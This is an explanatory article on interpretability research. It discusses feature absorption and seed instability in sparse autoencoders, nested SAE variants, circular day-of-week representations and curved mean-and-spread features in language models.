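1. Fit a linear probe for each first letter, and find the SAE entries that best detect that letter.
2. Collect the words on which those entries fail but the probe succeeds.
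3. Count a case of absorption if another entry is active on the word and points strongly along the probe's direction.

In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where a separate entry for that word was active. Removing the "short" entry lowered the score of the correct letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, while removing any other entry changed this gap by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Shi and colleagues caution that the rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and that the tests on trained models cover only first letters. The rates therefore don't show how often "France" absorbs "country".

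*C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistency across samples to the training of an SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the penalty reduced the absorption rate from 0.199 in an ordinary dictionary to 0.059 without making the reconstructions less useful to the model. A stronger penalty reduced the rate to 0.043 but made the model's predictions somewhat worse. Splitting was already rare without the penalty. The average number of entries per letter fell from 1.115 to 1.077, or from 29 entries to 28 across the 26 letters. Rare letters didn't have more absorption than common ones.

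### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training an SAE starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary listed the model's true features, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the entries of each pair twice, once by the weights that detect an entry and once by the direction that writes it back. Each matching paired every entry in one SAE with exactly one entry in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted an entry as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

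In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer, with the same data in the same order. They looked only at the writing directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. The table compares their result with three others, including one by Leask and colleagues that Shi and colleagues report.

| Study | Model | Entries | Share of entries with a match in another run |
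| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% on average |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different models, types of SAE and matching rules, so size alone doesn't explain the decline. But Paulo and Belrose also compared dictionaries of different sizes on Pythia alone, and the larger ones overlapped less. Longer training increased the overlap. Some of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and the entry paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

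The average of 75 percent includes two quite different groups. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 52 percent of entries were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Training on ten times as much text still left about 8 percent unstable. Removing unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable ones, although the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries to make up for their lower activity.

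They also tested a possible cause with artificial data made from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in the same plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. The entries for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the region they covered was similar across runs. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to describe it, so SAEs with different seeds may learn different ones. The unstable entries in GPT-2 also covered a reproducible region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for every unstable entry.

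### Nested dictionaries

One way to address these problems is to build a hierarchy into the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, train the first few entries to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. In the France example, suppose "country" is in the first group and "France" is not. If the country entry is active for France, the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. If the France entry has absorbed it, the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with an error of 2. Absorption still reduces activity, but it now increases the first group's error, so nesting should discourage it.

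Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method, HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well with its few most active entries as well as with a larger number. They compared it with the ordinary TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of active entries, and with the older method that penalises total activity:

| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained | Unstable entries | Stable entries |
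| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| Activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The nested dictionary explained slightly less variance than TopK with the same number of active entries, but this doesn't account for its stability. Its explained variance falls between those of the two smaller TopK settings, and it had fewer unstable entries than either. The nested method therefore improves stability across seeds. The plain activity penalty was even more stable but explained less variance. These results don't measure absorption, which *C²R* reduced without imposing a hierarchy.

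Shi and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance. Finding "country" above "France" in a nested dictionary is weak evidence that the model organises them that way. One would also have to show that the "country" entry affects the model's answers about France as it does those about other countries.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from features that have more than one dimension, since many different sets of entries can cover the same plane. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a feature is more than a sum of simpler ones. They call it reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into two parts that are either

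1. statistically independent, so that knowing one part tells you nothing about the other, or
2. never active together.

Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way. A dog-breed feature that gives each breed its own perpendicular direction is reducible in the second way, as is a country feature of the same form.

Days of the week exclude one another just as countries do, but the days lie on a circle in the models that Engels and colleagues studied. No rotation of the circle makes its two coordinates independent, because knowing one narrows the other to two possible values, and no rotation leaves one coordinate at zero for most of the points. The days would be reducible if a model stored them along seven perpendicular directions, so the test depends on how a model stores a concept and not on the concept itself.

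Real hidden states never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure two quantities. The first is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. A feature is a good candidate for being irreducible if the first is high and the second is low.

To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped the entries of a GPT-2 SAE by angle and reconstructed hidden states from one group at a time. In the plane where the days formed the clearest circle, the first measure was 0.95 bits and the second was 47.5 percent. Averaged over several planes, the two measures ranked the days group ninth out of 1,000. Both measures give a degree rather than a yes or no, and Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. A model could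 also produce a circle by compressing several correlated one-dimensional features, as Prieto and colleagues' network did with the months.

The circle meets the requirement of linear decodability if we allow two readouts. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the hidden state to the cosine and sine of the day's angle, which gives one readout for each.

A single readout can separate any one day from the other six, so seven such detectors would all reach 100 percent accuracy. They would also do so if the days were represented by seven perpendicular directions, so their accuracy doesn't show that the days form a circle. To find the circle, one has to compare the directions or plot the states.

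The shape matters when a model does arithmetic with days. Adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, which uses both coordinates. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. They then set the two coordinates to those of another day and replaced the rest of the hidden state with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire state. This shows that the circle is enough for the task when the rest of the state is averaged, although the model may normally use other information too.

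When researchers moved Mistral's state to points inside and outside the circle, its answers depended mostly on the angle. The midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is only 22 percent of the radius from the circle's center. Moving the state along that path therefore changes both which day it expresses and how strongly it expresses any day.

### Curved surfaces for an inferred mean and spread

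A feature can also curve through more than two dimensions. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so the model had inferred both the mean and the spread. The hidden states for means from 300 to 700, with the spread fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve. Varying the spread with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve. Adding the two curves did not reproduce the states for other combinations of mean and spread, so the model doesn't store the two quantities as separate, additive parts.

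The mean is still linearly decodable, at least as a choice among separate values. Sarfati and colleagues fitted one readout for each of nine means and chose the mean with the highest readout. On held-out states, this choice was right 87 percent of the time in the first layer and 99 percent in the last. If we allow a failure rate of 5 percent, the mean would pass in the last layer but not in the first. They reported these accuracies only for the mean, so their results don't show how well the spread can be decoded.

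A probe that separated means of 300 and 350 worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a limit on describing the mean with one direction, but it doesn't rule out a single readout for the whole range. For example, let m run from −1 for a mean of 300 to 1 for a mean of 700, and let the hidden state be (m, m²). The readout (1, 0) gives m exactly. But a probe along the step from m = −1 to m = −0.75, which is about (0.25, −0.44), would put 650 and 700 in the wrong order, because the step between them is about (0.25, 0.44).

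The midpoint of the straight line between the two ends of this curve is (0, 1), but the state for a mean of 500 is (0, 0). The readout gives 0 for both, so it can't detect that the midpoint is off the curve. If later layers use the second number to set the spread, the model will predict the right mean with the wrong spread at the midpoint.

Sarfati and colleagues observed this kind of error when they steered the model. They added the difference between the average states for 300 and 700 until the predicted mean reached 500, and the predicted spread became much too large. Moving the state along the curve instead kept the spread close to 100. All their tests used lists of numbers, and such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary text.

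A dictionary of straight directions can describe a curve only piece by piece. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of SAE on curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. Most entries responded to one stretch of a curve, and reconstruction kept improving as more entries were allowed, well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupied. To represent years, most dictionaries used some entries for decades and others for final digits. Statistics of which entries were active together separated the groups of entries for colours, days and temperatures, but the angles between their directions did not.
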